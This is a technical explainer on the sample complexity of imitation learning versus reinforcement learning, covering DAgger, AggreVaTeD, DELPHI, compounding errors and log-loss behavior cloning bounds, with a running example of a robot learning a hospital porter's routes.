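One experiment used 400 sets of handwritten algebra equations. The learner was given images of the symbols and had to build a tree, one decision at a time, showing how the symbols depend on one another. The expert's choices came from the correct trees in the training data. The score was the share of symbols that the learner attached to the right parent, and a random policy scored about 0.15. The LSTM networks could retain earlier observations, while the other networks received only the most recent symbols.

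| Training method | LSTM | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTeD | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| Supervised learning, then reinforcement learning | 0.826 | 0.386 |
| Supervised learning on the expert's decisions | 0.813 | 0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.256 | 0.227 |

With LSTMs, the scores of AggreVaTeD and supervised learning differ by roughly 0.1, which is about the reported variation of either score. The difference between AggreVaTeD and reinforcement learning is far larger. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised network improved that network only slightly.

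Another experiment used Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the learner has to swing upright. With 200 steps per episode, an untrained network would most likely never receive any reward, much as on the tree. In 6 of 10 trials, the reinforcement learning methods did not improve at all. AggreVaTeD outperformed its own expert by 5.8 percent. When the learner received only the positions of the links, AggreVaTeD still reached 92 percent of the expert's performance, and reinforcement learning again made no progress. The reinforcement learning methods were REINFORCE and a related policy-gradient method as they stood in 2017, so these results don't show how later methods would compare.

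### The cost of producing the expert

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Acrobot expert. They used a deep Q-network, which learns to predict the value of each action, and obtained the experts for their simulated walking robots in a similar way. The comparison does not include the episodes needed to train those experts. In these experiments, imitation passed on the result of a search that had already taken place. This can still save episodes overall if many learners use the same expert, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to solve a task for the first time.

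The parsing expert needed no search, because people had already supplied the correct trees. A porter who has worked in the hospital for years doesn't need to search either. But Li notes that access to an expert "does not come for free", because a person must spend time answering, and estimating values with a simulator can take a lot of computation. The theorems compare learners once an expert is available, and they give no guarantees for tasks that nobody can yet do.

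If the expert's time is limited, a learner can do most of the exploring itself. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the expert's value function is linear in d known features and the learner can return to the state it has just left and try again. Even with these resets, the learner may need exponentially many samples if it has no expert to query. The paper's algorithm, DELPHI, needs a number of expert queries that is proportional to d, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the horizon.

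DELPHI picks the most optimistic weights for the value function that fit the expert's answers so far. In each state, it tries every action several times and looks for one whose reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current state. If no action fits, the expert's action doesn't fit either, so DELPHI queries the expert for that action and gets an equation that the weights violate. With exact measurements, this can happen at most d + 1 times, because each new equation is independent of the earlier ones. If DELPHI always finds an action that fits, the predicted value is accurate, and because the weights were chosen optimistically, the policy does at least as well as the expert.

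This approach also works in the example with random branches. The expert's value is 1 in every branch, so a single feature describes it, and the learner can try both doors and keep the one that leads to the reward. But the learner has to be able to go back and try again whenever it uses the policy, not only during training.

DELPHI needs only polynomial exploration, but the amount can be enormous. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴, where B limits the size of the weights. With 10 features, 20 steps, three actions, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 150 trillion interactions, far more than it takes to try all 3.5 billion paths of a 20-step, three-action tree. Amortila and colleagues also prove that any learner limited to polynomial exploration needs at least on the order of √d expert queries, so the number of queries can't fall much further.

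### Examples built to be hard

A tree with one rewarded leaf is an artificial task. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed the hard examples in their work on observation, as is standard for lower bounds. Their paper *Deeply AggreVaTeD* proves only a polynomial gap between imitation and reinforcement learning for decision processes in general.

Du and colleagues argue that their lower bounds are not pathological, since they hold for almost any features. However, their construction still puts the reward in a single leaf. Acrobot is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, because researchers did not design that benchmark to prove a lower bound.

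Sun (2019), in *Towards Generalization and Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most successes of reinforcement learning until then relied on random exploration, and treats demonstrations as an additional source of information. On this view, the exponential gap shows how much that information can reduce the number of samples needed, not that imitation is a better algorithm for the same problem.

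### Doing better than the expert

Most of these guarantees ensure only that the learner will come close to the expert's performance. Demonstrations alone give it little basis for doing better, because they don't show which of the expert's decisions were good and which were bad. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tries to surpass the expert by rewarding the learner for exploring unfamiliar states as well as for resembling the expert, but acknowledges that this depends on a task in which seeking novelty also brings reward.

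Cost-to-go values give the learner a more direct way to outperform the expert. Suppose that at junction 7 the porter habitually takes the middle corridor, worth 0.6, although the left one is worth 0.9. Behavior cloning copies the habit. A learner that compares the values goes left and gains 0.3 on every trip that reaches the junction. If it takes the highest-valued corridor at every junction, it does at least as well as the porter, and better if he habitually takes a lower-valued corridor anywhere on its route. The guarantee for AggreVaTe includes this gain. The learner's cost is at most the expert's, minus a term for the improvements available in the states the learner visited, plus an error that shrinks with more episodes. This explains how AggreVaTeD could beat its expert on Acrobot.

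The improvement is limited because the values assume that the expert takes over after a single action. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) construct a case in which, if the expert finishes the episode, one action leads to a loss of 1 and another to a slightly higher loss. The learner chooses the first action, although the second would lead to a much lower loss if the learner's own policy finished the episode.

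Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS, sometimes lets the expert finish the episode and sometimes the learner. It aims for a policy that does well compared with the expert and that changing any single decision would not improve much. If the expert never finishes an episode, the problem turns back into reinforcement learning, which they describe as much harder. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts the idea to language models by training with AggreVaTeD for a set number of rounds and then switching to reinforcement learning.

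## Compounding errors and the quadratic cost of long tasks

On the tree, one recorded walk gave the learner the right action for every state it would meet. A robot trained on the porter's trips usually learns less. Even if it picks his corridor at 999 of every 1,000 junctions he visits, one wrong turn can lead to compounding errors. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

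The first examples below use a longer courier trip, with H = 100 junctions and a dense reward of up to one point at each, so a perfect trip earns 100 points.

### From error rate to lost reward

Let η be the learner's error rate, the share of the expert's decisions on which the learner would have chosen differently. Supervised learning can measure and reduce η, but η covers only states the expert visits. For a deterministic expert, the bound follows in four steps.

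1. Let the expert and the learner make the same trip side by side, with the same chance events. They stay together until the learner first picks a different action.
2. Until then, the learner is in the expert's states. The probability that they separate at step h is therefore at most η_h, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
3. After separating at step h, the learner can lose at most the rewards of the remaining H − h + 1 steps.
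4. The performance gap is therefore at most the sum of η_h · (H − h + 1) over all steps. Replacing each H − h + 1 with H gives H · (η₁ + … + η_H), which equals H²η.

With η = 0.001 and H = 100, the bound is 10 points. If errors are equally likely at every step, the sum in step 4 is only about 5. It reaches 10 only if the errors occur at the very start of the trip.

Ross and Bagnell's example of this has three states and two actions. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) restate it in full in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, and it can be set in the hospital. Every trip starts in the lobby, where going left leads to the ward and going right leads to the basement. The robot then stays on whichever floor it reaches for the other 99 steps. The porter goes left in the lobby and always goes right in the ward. He would go left in the basement, but he never goes there. The robot earns a point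 each time it does what the porter would do.

Now take a robot that wrongly turns right in the lobby on one trip in ten, copies the porter perfectly in the ward, and always turns the wrong way in the basement. On the porter's own trips it errs only at the first of 100 junctions, with probability 0.1, so η is 0.1/100 = 0.001. But on the trips when it turns right in the lobby, it loses all 100 points. Its average loss is therefore 10, which equals the bound.

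This proves that such a policy can exist, not that behavior cloning would choose it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that cloning has a gap of zero on this example after a single demonstration, because the demonstration shows a left turn in the lobby and a robot that copies it never reaches the basement.

Errors can also compound when they are spread evenly. Suppose a program predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each symbol equals the one before. It copies its own previous prediction, and miscopies with probability 0.001. After one slip, every symbol is wrong until another slip switches the program back to the correct symbol. By a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006, the expected number of wrong symbols in a sequence of 100 is 4.7. The expected number would be 0.1 if the program always saw the correct previous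 symbol.

Quadratic growth in the task length H is still far slower than the exponential growth of the search tree. For a task with two actions and 100 steps, H² is 10,000, while the tree has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰. The dispute over whether the bound should scale with H² or H concerns a factor of 100 in this example. Both bounds are polynomial, so the dispute is separate from the question of how demonstrations avoid the factor A^H.

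### The performance difference lemma

If someone put the porter down in the basement, he would earn a point at every junction. The robot loses 100 points there because it doesn't know what to do, and more demonstrations from the ward would not teach it. To separate the cost of a mistake from the cost of what the learner does afterwards, theorists use an identity called the performance difference lemma:

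J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₕ E[Q(xₕ, expert's action) − Q(xₕ, learner's action)].

Here xₕ is the state the learner itself reaches at step h, and Q is the expert's value function, which assumes the expert acts from the next step on. At junction 7 of the short trip, the three corridors were worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0, so a robot that takes the middle corridor when the porter would go left adds 0.3 to the sum.

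The proof uses hybrid policies that follow the learner for the first h steps and the expert after that. The hybrid is the expert when h = 0 and the learner when h = H. Raising h by one means that the learner, rather than the expert, makes one decision, in a state that the learner's own actions led to. The expert still makes every later decision. The resulting change in expected reward is one term of the sum, and the H changes add up to the whole gap between the expert and the learner.

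Each term is zero when the learner agrees with the expert. When it disagrees, the term is at most the recoverability μ, the most reward the learner can lose from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. The gap is therefore at most μHη′, where η′ is the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches.

In the three-state example, μ is 1 because the porter could earn every later point. On one trip in ten the robot is wrong at all 100 junctions, so its error rate on its own trips, η′, is 0.1 and μHη′ is again 10. If the robot learned the porter's rule for the basement but still took the wrong turn in the lobby on one trip in ten, η′ would fall to 0.001 and the gap to 0.1.

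### DAgger

To reduce η′, the learner needs labels for the states that it reaches. The standard way to collect them is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Record some trips by the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy for a batch of trips. In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions, so that a poor policy doesn't spend all its time in states that a better one would never reach.
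3. Ask the expert what he would have done in every state on these trips.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation data.

AggreVaTe, from the previous section, follows the same pattern with cost-to-go values in place of action labels.

This process might not settle down, because each new policy visits new states and so changes the data. Ross and colleagues address this with a result from online learning, where a player makes a choice in each round and then learns the loss for every possible choice. With a no-regret method, the gap between the player's average loss and that of the best single choice in hindsight goes to zero as the rounds continue.

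In DAgger, the choice in each round is the current policy, and the loss of any policy in that round is its error rate on the states the current policy has just visited. The current policy's loss is therefore its error rate on the states it visits itself, which is the η′ in the lemma. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The error rate isn't convex, so the learner trains on a convex substitute that is never smaller than the error rate.

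After K rounds, the average loss is at most η_best + γ_K. Here η_best is the loss of the best single policy in the class on all the collected states, and γ_K is the average regret. At least one of the K policies does no worse than the average, so its performance gap is at most

μH(η_best + γ_K).

γ_K falls roughly as 1/K, so about μH rounds are enough to reduce its contribution to a constant, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming unlimited trips in each round. With only a few trips per round, the guarantee requires on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) rounds, or about 30,000 for μ = 1, H = 100 and δ = 0.05.

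DAgger needed far fewer rounds in practice. Ross and colleagues used a human expert to train a linear controller to steer in the video game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Supervised learning on the expert's laps did not improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one training lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track.

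In Super Mario Bros., the supervised controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its demonstrations did not include that situation. DAgger's controllers ran into the obstacles, received the expert's labels there, and learned to get free. On handwritten words, the gain was much smaller, with DAgger recognizing 85.5 percent of the letters and supervised learning 83.6 percent. In that task, the previous letter is the only part of the input that depends on the program's earlier decisions.

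For a finite policy class Π that contains a deterministic expert's policy, Foster and colleagues state a bound on the gap of order μH log |Π|/n after n interactive episodes. The standard analysis of behavior cloning gives RH log |Π|/n from n demonstrations. With a million policies, H = R = 100, μ = 1 and a permitted gap of one point, the bounds require about 1,400 episodes and 138,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. Part of this difference comes from the standard analysis, since Foster and colleagues' own bound for behavior cloning removes the extra factor of H for many policy classes.

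### When one mistake is cheap

Recoverability depends on both the environment and the expert. It is small if a wrong corridor rejoins the route at the next junction, or if the porter knows a quick way back from anywhere. More generally, according to Ross and colleagues, μ stays bounded however long the task is if the expert's behavior makes the effect of an early mistake shrink by a fixed factor at every step. For example, if a wrong turn loses one point immediately, then half as much at each step as at the previous one, the total loss is never more than two points. The kart game similarly limits the effect of a fall by putting the kart back in the middle of the track.

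Now suppose that the right-hand door in the lobby leads outside and locks behind the robot. Even the porter could not earn any more points from there, so μ is 100, the same as H. A robot that takes this door on one trip in ten loses 10 points on average, and labels for the states outside would not help. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the robot would have to take it on only one trip in a thousand. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves a general version of this. When μ is proportional to H, an error rate of κ in a single state can cause a loss on the order of κH², even if the expert labels the learner's own states. To reduce the loss to order κH, the learner would have to reduce its error rate in that state by a factor of about H.

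*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes three small environments in which the expert can recover from a mistake in one step, in k steps, or never. Behavior cloning can lose on the order of H²η in all three. With k-step recovery, DAgger's loss is on the order of kHη, which is 0.5 points for k = 5 in the running example. If recovery is impossible, every algorithm can lose on the order of H²η.

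### What S states and N demonstrations allow

The bound H²η takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how small a gap any learner can guarantee from N demonstrations in a task with S states. They allow the expert to follow a different rule at each step, so what the porter does at junction 7 on step 3 does not show what he would do there on step 12.

For a deterministic expert who visits k states, copying the recorded actions gives an expected gap of at most Rk/(eN), as in the previous section. If each combination of a state and a step counts separately, k is SH, and with dense rewards R is H, so the bound becomes SH²/(eN). With 50 junctions and 20 steps, about 7,400 demonstrations reduce this bound to one point out of 20. When the porter used one rule throughout the trip, 370 were enough for the same relative gap. If the expert acts at random, the learner copies the recorded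 frequencies, and Rajaraman and colleagues' bound gains a factor of log N.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order SH²/N in the worst case without knowing the dynamics. Their hard example has one common state, one trap, and S − 2 rare states, each of which has probability 1/(N + 1) at every step. The expert's action always leads to a fresh random draw from the rare and common states. Any other action leads to the trap, which gives no reward for the rest of the episode.

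At a given step, a rare state is missing from all N demonstrations with probability about 1/e (37 percent), and the learner can only guess how to act in a missing state. Its chance of falling into the trap is therefore of order S/N at each step and Sh/N by step h. The total lost reward over all H steps is of order SH²/N.

The same limit applies even if the learner can query the expert during N episodes of its own. Leaving the expert's path leads to the trap, where the expert's answers are useless, so the learner can do no better than follow the expert and collect ordinary demonstrations. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because a single mistake here can lose all the remaining reward, which makes μ about as large as H. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that, in earlier results, interaction can reduce the number of samples considerably when μ is much smaller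 than H.

Reinforcement learning also has polynomial sample complexity when the number of states is small. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares the best possible gap from demonstrations, SH²/N, with the best possible gap from reward-only learning, √(H³SA/N). For the hospital with 50 junctions, 20 steps and three corridors, and a permitted gap of one point, the reward-only learner needs about 60 times as many episodes as the imitator needs demonstrations, ignoring constants, which is a large difference but not an exponential one.

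### Knowing the dynamics

A robot with a floor plan can work out how to return to the porter's route after a wrong turn. Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that a learner that knows all the transition probabilities can bring its performance within order SH^(3/2)/N of a deterministic expert's. For H = 100, this is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants.

MIMIC-MD divides the demonstrations into two halves and copies every action recorded in the first. While a trajectory stays in states recorded in that half, the algorithm can calculate exactly where the expert would go, because it has both the expert's actions and the dynamics. It uses the second half to estimate where the expert ends up after passing through an unrecorded state. It then chooses actions in the unrecorded states so that it reaches each state about as often as the expert does.

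By step h, only a fraction of about Sh/N of the expert's trips have passed through an unrecorded state. Estimating a distribution over S states from N trips normally gives an error of order √(S/N). Since the learner needs the estimate only for this small fraction, the error is multiplied by √(Sh/N), which reduces it to S√h/N. Summing over all steps gives SH^(3/2)/N.

The 2021 follow-up proved that no algorithm can reduce the power of H below 3/2 in general when there are at least three states. In its main example, the robot waits at a desk, and at each step there is a 1/N chance that a call sends it to a fork. One room beyond the fork earns a point for every remaining step, and the other earns nothing. A fixed list of coin flips determines which room the expert chooses at each step. N demonstrations leave a constant fraction of this list unknown. The learner doesn't know which room earns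 points, so it has to match how often the expert goes to each.

The learner's errors partly cancel because it goes to one room too often at some steps and too rarely at others. After h steps, the error is of order √h/N instead of h/N, and the sum over all steps is of order H^(3/2)/N. In the trap example, the errors don't cancel because every mistake reduces the reward.

An expert who always took the better room would show which one it was the first time he reached the fork. Rajaraman and colleagues show that if the learner knows the expert is optimal, an efficient algorithm reduces the gap in this example to order H/N, up to a logarithmic factor. If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, knowing that the expert is optimal does not help in the worst case. They also show that MIMIC-MD can run in polynomial time, which was unclear in 2020.

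### Practice without further questions

A learner that can practice in the environment but can't query the expert again has to learn the dynamics itself. Brantley and colleagues' method, DRIL, does this indirectly. It trains several policies on random resamples of the demonstrations. These policies agree in states the expert visited and tend to disagree elsewhere, so the learner treats disagreement as a penalty and uses reinforcement learning to avoid it. In the three-state example, the policies disagree about the basement, so practice teaches the robot to go left in the lobby.

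DRIL guarantees a gap of at most 3μκHη, where κ is small if the demonstrations cover the expert's states well and the policies disagree strongly everywhere else. Here η also stands for the error left over from training. In the three-state example κ is about 12, so for η = 0.001 and H = 100 the bound is 3.6 points, compared with 10 for behavior cloning. DRIL's bound is better than the cloning bound only when 3μκ is smaller than H, and the learner generally can't calculate κ in advance.

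Adversarial imitation uses practice more directly. It repeatedly looks for the reward function under which the expert outscores the learner by the most, then improves the learner's policy for that reward. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists a 2023 algorithm, MB-TAIL, that matches the H^(3/2) rate without knowing the dynamics beforehand. For the 20-step hospital and a gap of one point, this cuts the number of demonstrations by a factor of about 4.5. But it takes on the order of 60 million practice episodes, ignoring constants, so it makes sense only when episodes are very easy to run, as in a simulator.

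MB-AIL, the algorithm introduced in the 2025 work, also applies when there are too many states to list. After each practice episode, it updates its choice of reward function and keeps every model of the environment that explains the transitions seen so far reasonably well. It then adopts the policy that performs best under the most favorable of these models. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, while the number cloning needs depends on log |Π|. The number of practice episodes depends on the complexity of the candidate models. When total reward is between 0 and 1, the numbers of demonstrations and episodes MB-AIL needs don't grow with H, except through logarithmic factors and any growth in the reward and model classes.

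This saves demonstrations on some tasks but not others. The porter's policy class had log |Π| of about 1,100 when he could use a different rule at each step. For a gap of 0.05 and total reward of at most 1, cloning needs about 22,000 demonstrations. With 100 candidate reward functions, MB-AIL needs about 900, ignoring constants, plus the practice. For a class of a million policies, cloning needs only about 340 and is the better choice. Cloning also has an advantage when a deterministic expert acts in a very random environment, because it has to match only the expert's actions, while adversarial imitation has to match how often the expert reaches each state.

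Viano and colleagues prove that a learner that knows only a small class of rewards containing the true one cannot learn efficiently in general, even when each episode has only two decisions and the learner can query the expert. MB-AIL's guarantee also requires a class of environment models that contains the true one.

In experiments with 64 demonstrations and three random seeds, MB-AIL scored 5,816 on Humanoid, a simulated human body that has to walk. The expert scored 5,885 and behavior cloning 343. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MB-AIL scored 3,451 and behavior cloning 2,857, a much smaller difference.

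Practice can also lead a learner into states from which it can't return. Some methods avoid this by penalizing every unfamiliar state, which also limits what the learner can learn. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) instead rewards exploring unfamiliar states when a learned model predicts that the learner can get back to the expert's route. In a simulated maze, looking further ahead with the model gave more accurate predictions of whether the learner would recover within 15 steps.

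## Log-loss behavior cloning and the sources of horizon dependence

The H² bound for behavior cloning is derived from an error rate averaged over single decisions. Foster and colleagues instead compare whole trajectories, and for a deterministic expert they obtain a bound in which H does not appear. Their learner is ordinary behavior cloning trained with log loss, which is already common in practice.

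### Log loss and the probability of a whole trip

The simplest kind of behavior cloning counts the decisions on which a policy differs from the expert. Log loss also accounts for the policy's confidence. When the expert takes action a in state x, the loss is log(1/π(a | x)), where π(a | x) is the probability the policy gives that action. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The learner sums the loss over all H decisions in all n demonstrations and chooses the policy in Π with the smallest total.

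Suppose two robots make the 20-junction trip. One picks the porter's corridor with probability 0.98 at every junction, the other with probability 0.6. The porter's corridor is always the most likely choice for both, so counting the junctions where a robot's most likely choice differs from the porter's would give zero for each. Their log losses are 0.4 and 10.2 per trip. The first robot would repeat the porter's entire trip with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and the second with probability about 0.00004.

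The log loss of a trip is directly related to the probability of repeating it. Under a policy π, a trajectory τ has probability

P_π(τ) = P(x₁) · π(a₁ | x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | x₂) · … · π(a_H | x_H).

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition terms are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy maximizes the sum, and the learner doesn't need to know them. Minimizing the total log loss therefore means choosing the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. A language model learns to predict the next word of human-written text in the same way, with the text so far as the state.

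To measure how close the result is to the expert, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over trajectories:

D² = Σ_τ (√P_expert(τ) − √P_learner(τ))².

D² is 0 if the learner is exactly as likely as the expert to produce each trip, and 2 if they have no trips in common. For the robot that repeats each of the porter's trips with probability 0.67, D² is about 0.37.

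Maximum likelihood keeps this distance small if the class contains the expert's policy. Consider one wrong policy at distance D² from the expert. For each demonstration, take the square root of its probability under the wrong policy divided by its probability under the expert's. The average of this number over the expert's trips is exactly 1 − D²/2. Multiplied together over n independent demonstrations, the numbers average (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The learner can prefer the wrong policy only if the product is at least 1, and a nonnegative quantity with a small average is rarely that large. The probability is at most the average itself. Adding up over all policies in the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's choice satisfies

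D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

H does not appear here because the argument treats each trajectory as a single observation. The bound also holds for experts that choose their actions at random.

### Why a wrong turn counts only once

The remaining step is to convert this distance into lost reward. For a deterministic expert, the proof uses ρ, the probability that the learner would differ from the expert at least once during a trip.

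1. Start with the expert's trips. At each state on the trip, let the learner choose an action without carrying it out. The probability that it matches the expert everywhere is the product of the probabilities it gives to the expert's actions. Averaged over the expert's trips, this product is 1 − ρ.
2. Now let the learner make its own trips. A trajectory that contains only the expert's choices has the same transition terms for both, so its probability under the learner is its probability under the expert times the same product. Adding up all such trajectories gives 1 − ρ again. The learner therefore departs from the expert at least once on a share ρ of its own trips, exactly as on the expert's.
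3. The learner keeps the reward from the trips without a departure. On the others it loses at most R, so the performance gap is at most Rρ.
4. A small D² forces ρ to be small, because a trajectory with even one departure has probability zero under a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues arrive at a performance gap of at most 4R · D².
5. Combining this with the bound on D² gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

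J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The 2 inside the logarithm only adds a small margin. The 8 could also be reduced to 2, since a direct calculation shows that ρ is at most D².

The second step avoids error amplification. The robot that went down to the basement on one trip in ten made far more errors per decision on its own trips than on the porter's, but in both cases 10 percent of trips had at least one error. The proof holds even if the robot never recovers, because the robot can lose at most R on one trip.

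Log loss is needed when the policy class contains policies that choose actions at random, as neural network policies usually do. If every policy in the class is deterministic, a policy that matches all the demonstrations has a log loss of zero, and one that misses a single action has an infinite loss, so counting mistakes would select the same policies. For such classes, the old algorithm was already good enough and only its analysis was too pessimistic.

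### Where the extra factor of H came from

The classical argument first bounds the error rate per decision, η, by about log(|Π|/δ)/n, then bounds the performance gap by RHη. Foster and colleagues point out that neither step can be improved in general. However, the two steps have different worst cases.

Suppose the robot takes the wrong turn only when the lobby is crowded, which happens on one trip in ten. This is a bad case for the second step, since one error in 100 decisions ruins the whole trip. Any demonstration that starts in a crowded lobby rules this policy out. The chance that none of 168 demonstrations starts in one is about 2 in 100 million, so even with a million such policies, the chance that 168 demonstrations fail to rule out at least one is at most about 2 percent. With η at 0.001, the first step suggests that a learner choosing from a million policies needs about 16,800 demonstrations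 to rule this policy out, 100 times as many.

The first step is tight when errors cluster, so that a bad trip is wrong at all 100 junctions. The errors then all fall on the same rare trips, so seeing 100 decisions per trip gives no more chance of noticing the problem than seeing one. But in that case η equals ρ, so the gap is at most Rη, without the factor H.

In the earlier comparison, with a million policies, 100 junctions and dense rewards, the usual bounds required about 138,000 demonstrations for cloning and 1,400 episodes for DAgger. The trajectory-level bound reduces the number for cloning to about 1,400 as well, again ignoring constants. With a sparse reward, the published guarantee for cloning can even be stronger than DAgger's, which is proportional to μH. For a 20-step trip where R is 1 and a single wrong turn can lose half a delivery, μH is 10, while the corresponding factor for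 cloning is R, which is 1.

### Reward range and parameter sharing

The new bound can still depend on H through R or log |Π|. With dense rewards, R equals H, so a task ten times as long needs ten times as many demonstrations to keep the gap within one point, but the same number to keep it within 1 percent of the maximum total reward.

The policy class matters more. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step, so a longer horizon adds nothing to learn. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, it must learn H rules from n examples each, and log |Π| is H times as large.

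The table omits constants and the δ term, and L is the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for one step.

| | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward, R = 1 | L/n | HL/n |
| Dense reward, R = H | HL/n | H²L/n |

The H² in the last cell agrees with the older lower bound of order SH²/N, which assumed dense rewards and an expert whose policy can change at every step. That bound is still valid, but it does not apply to stationary experts. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), which extends imitation theory to several agents acting at once, also concludes that for deterministic experts the horizon matters only when rewards are dense or the policy class is non-stationary.

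For a numerical case, take 1,000 states, 10 actions, a reward range of 1, δ = 0.05 and a permitted gap of 0.1. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, so log |Π| is about 2,303. The learner needs

n = 8 × log(2 × 10¹⁰⁰⁰ / 0.05) / 0.1 ≈ 184,500 demonstrations,

whether the trip has 10 steps or 10,000. With a separate policy for each of 100 steps, log |Π| rises to about 230,259 and the requirement to about 18.4 million.

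Many classes lie in between. Suppose the porter follows one rule for the first part of a 100-step trip and another for the rest, and the learner doesn't know when he switches. Two rules and 100 possible switching times give a log |Π| of about 4,610, which requires some 369,000 demonstrations. This policy is not stationary, but learning it takes only about twice as many demonstrations as learning one rule, because describing it requires just one more rule and a switching time.

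These figures are guarantees for any environment and any expert in the class, so a given task may need far less data. For the deterministic stationary policies in the example, the simpler elimination argument from earlier, log(|Π|/δ)/u, lowers the requirement to about 23,000. Counting the states missing from the demonstrations gives about 3,700 for an expected gap of 0.1, and about 180 if the expert visits only 50 of the 1,000 states. All of these bounds apply to a learner that copies the actions it has seen. The log-loss bound is looser here, but unlike the state-counting bound, it also applies when there are infinitely many states.

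The bound can be looser still for neural networks. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most 2^(16,000,000) policies. With that count, the formula gives nearly 900 million demonstrations for a gap of 0.1. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace the count with a finer measure of complexity. For example, a linear rule with d weights has a complexity roughly proportional to d if all steps share the weights, and to dH if each step has its own.

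The guarantee also needs realizability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without it, the error of log-loss cloning can grow with H no matter how many demonstrations the learner has.

### What interaction cannot improve

A small example shows why no method can remove the remaining factor of H for dense rewards. On each trip, the robot starts in the annex with probability 1/n and otherwise in the main building, and it stays in that building for all H steps. In the annex the porter always turns left or always turns right, and the robot earns a point each time it turns the same way. The class contains two policies, one for each direction.

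There is about a 37 percent chance (1/e) that the robot has never seen the annex after n trips. If it later starts there, it has to guess the direction and loses H/2 points on average. Multiplying these two factors by the 1/n chance of starting in the annex gives an expected gap of about H/(2en). The robot can't do better by asking questions during its own trips, because it can't control where it starts. Losing only one point for a single wrong turn doesn't reduce the gap either.

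Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order, H/n, for both interactive and non-interactive learners. The bound holds even in environments where mistakes are easy to correct. For stationary deterministic experts, interaction therefore has no general advantage over log-loss cloning, apart from constants and the dependence on the policy class.

This is a worst-case statement. Interaction can still help when the policies differ from step to step, as earlier work had found, and Foster and colleagues name exploration as another way it can help. For example, a porter might never use a side corridor whose signs would show which of many rules he follows. His demonstrations would not include that corridor, but a robot could go there and ask him. Better access to the expert may also let a learner represent what it needs more simply. The lower bound doesn't rule out either kind of gain on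 a particular task.

### Experts that choose at random

The symmetry between the expert's trips and the learner's helps little when the expert acts randomly. Two porters who each flip a coin at every junction will soon take different routes, even if they follow the same policy. The probability of a disagreement is then close to 1 and does not measure lost reward.

Instead, Foster and colleagues measure how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. Let V(x) be the average of the expert's Q values in state x, weighted by how often it takes each action. Define

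σ² = Σₕ E[(Q(xₕ, aₕ) − V(xₕ))²],

where the average runs over the expert's own trips. Each term is the variance in expected reward that comes from the choice at one step. The performance gap of log-loss cloning is then at most of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R log(|Π|/δ) / n,

with an additional factor logarithmic in n in the second term. For a deterministic expert σ² is zero, which leaves the faster rate. Otherwise the first term dominates once n is large. Halving the gap takes twice as many demonstrations at the fast rate and four times as many at the slow one.

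The slow rate comes from having to estimate the expert's random choices. Suppose the porter chooses between two routes in the lobby, with a fixed probability close to one half. One route earns a point at each of 100 steps and the other earns nothing, but the robot has only demonstrations and doesn't know which is which. Its safest policy is to take each route as often as he does. With n demonstrations, its estimate of his probability is off by about 0.4/√n on average, as with any estimate of a coin's bias. Its expected reward therefore differs from his by about 40/√n points on average, and is lower in about half of all cases. Reducing the average difference to one point takes around 1,600 demonstrations. If the porter always took the same route, one demonstration would be enough to learn it.

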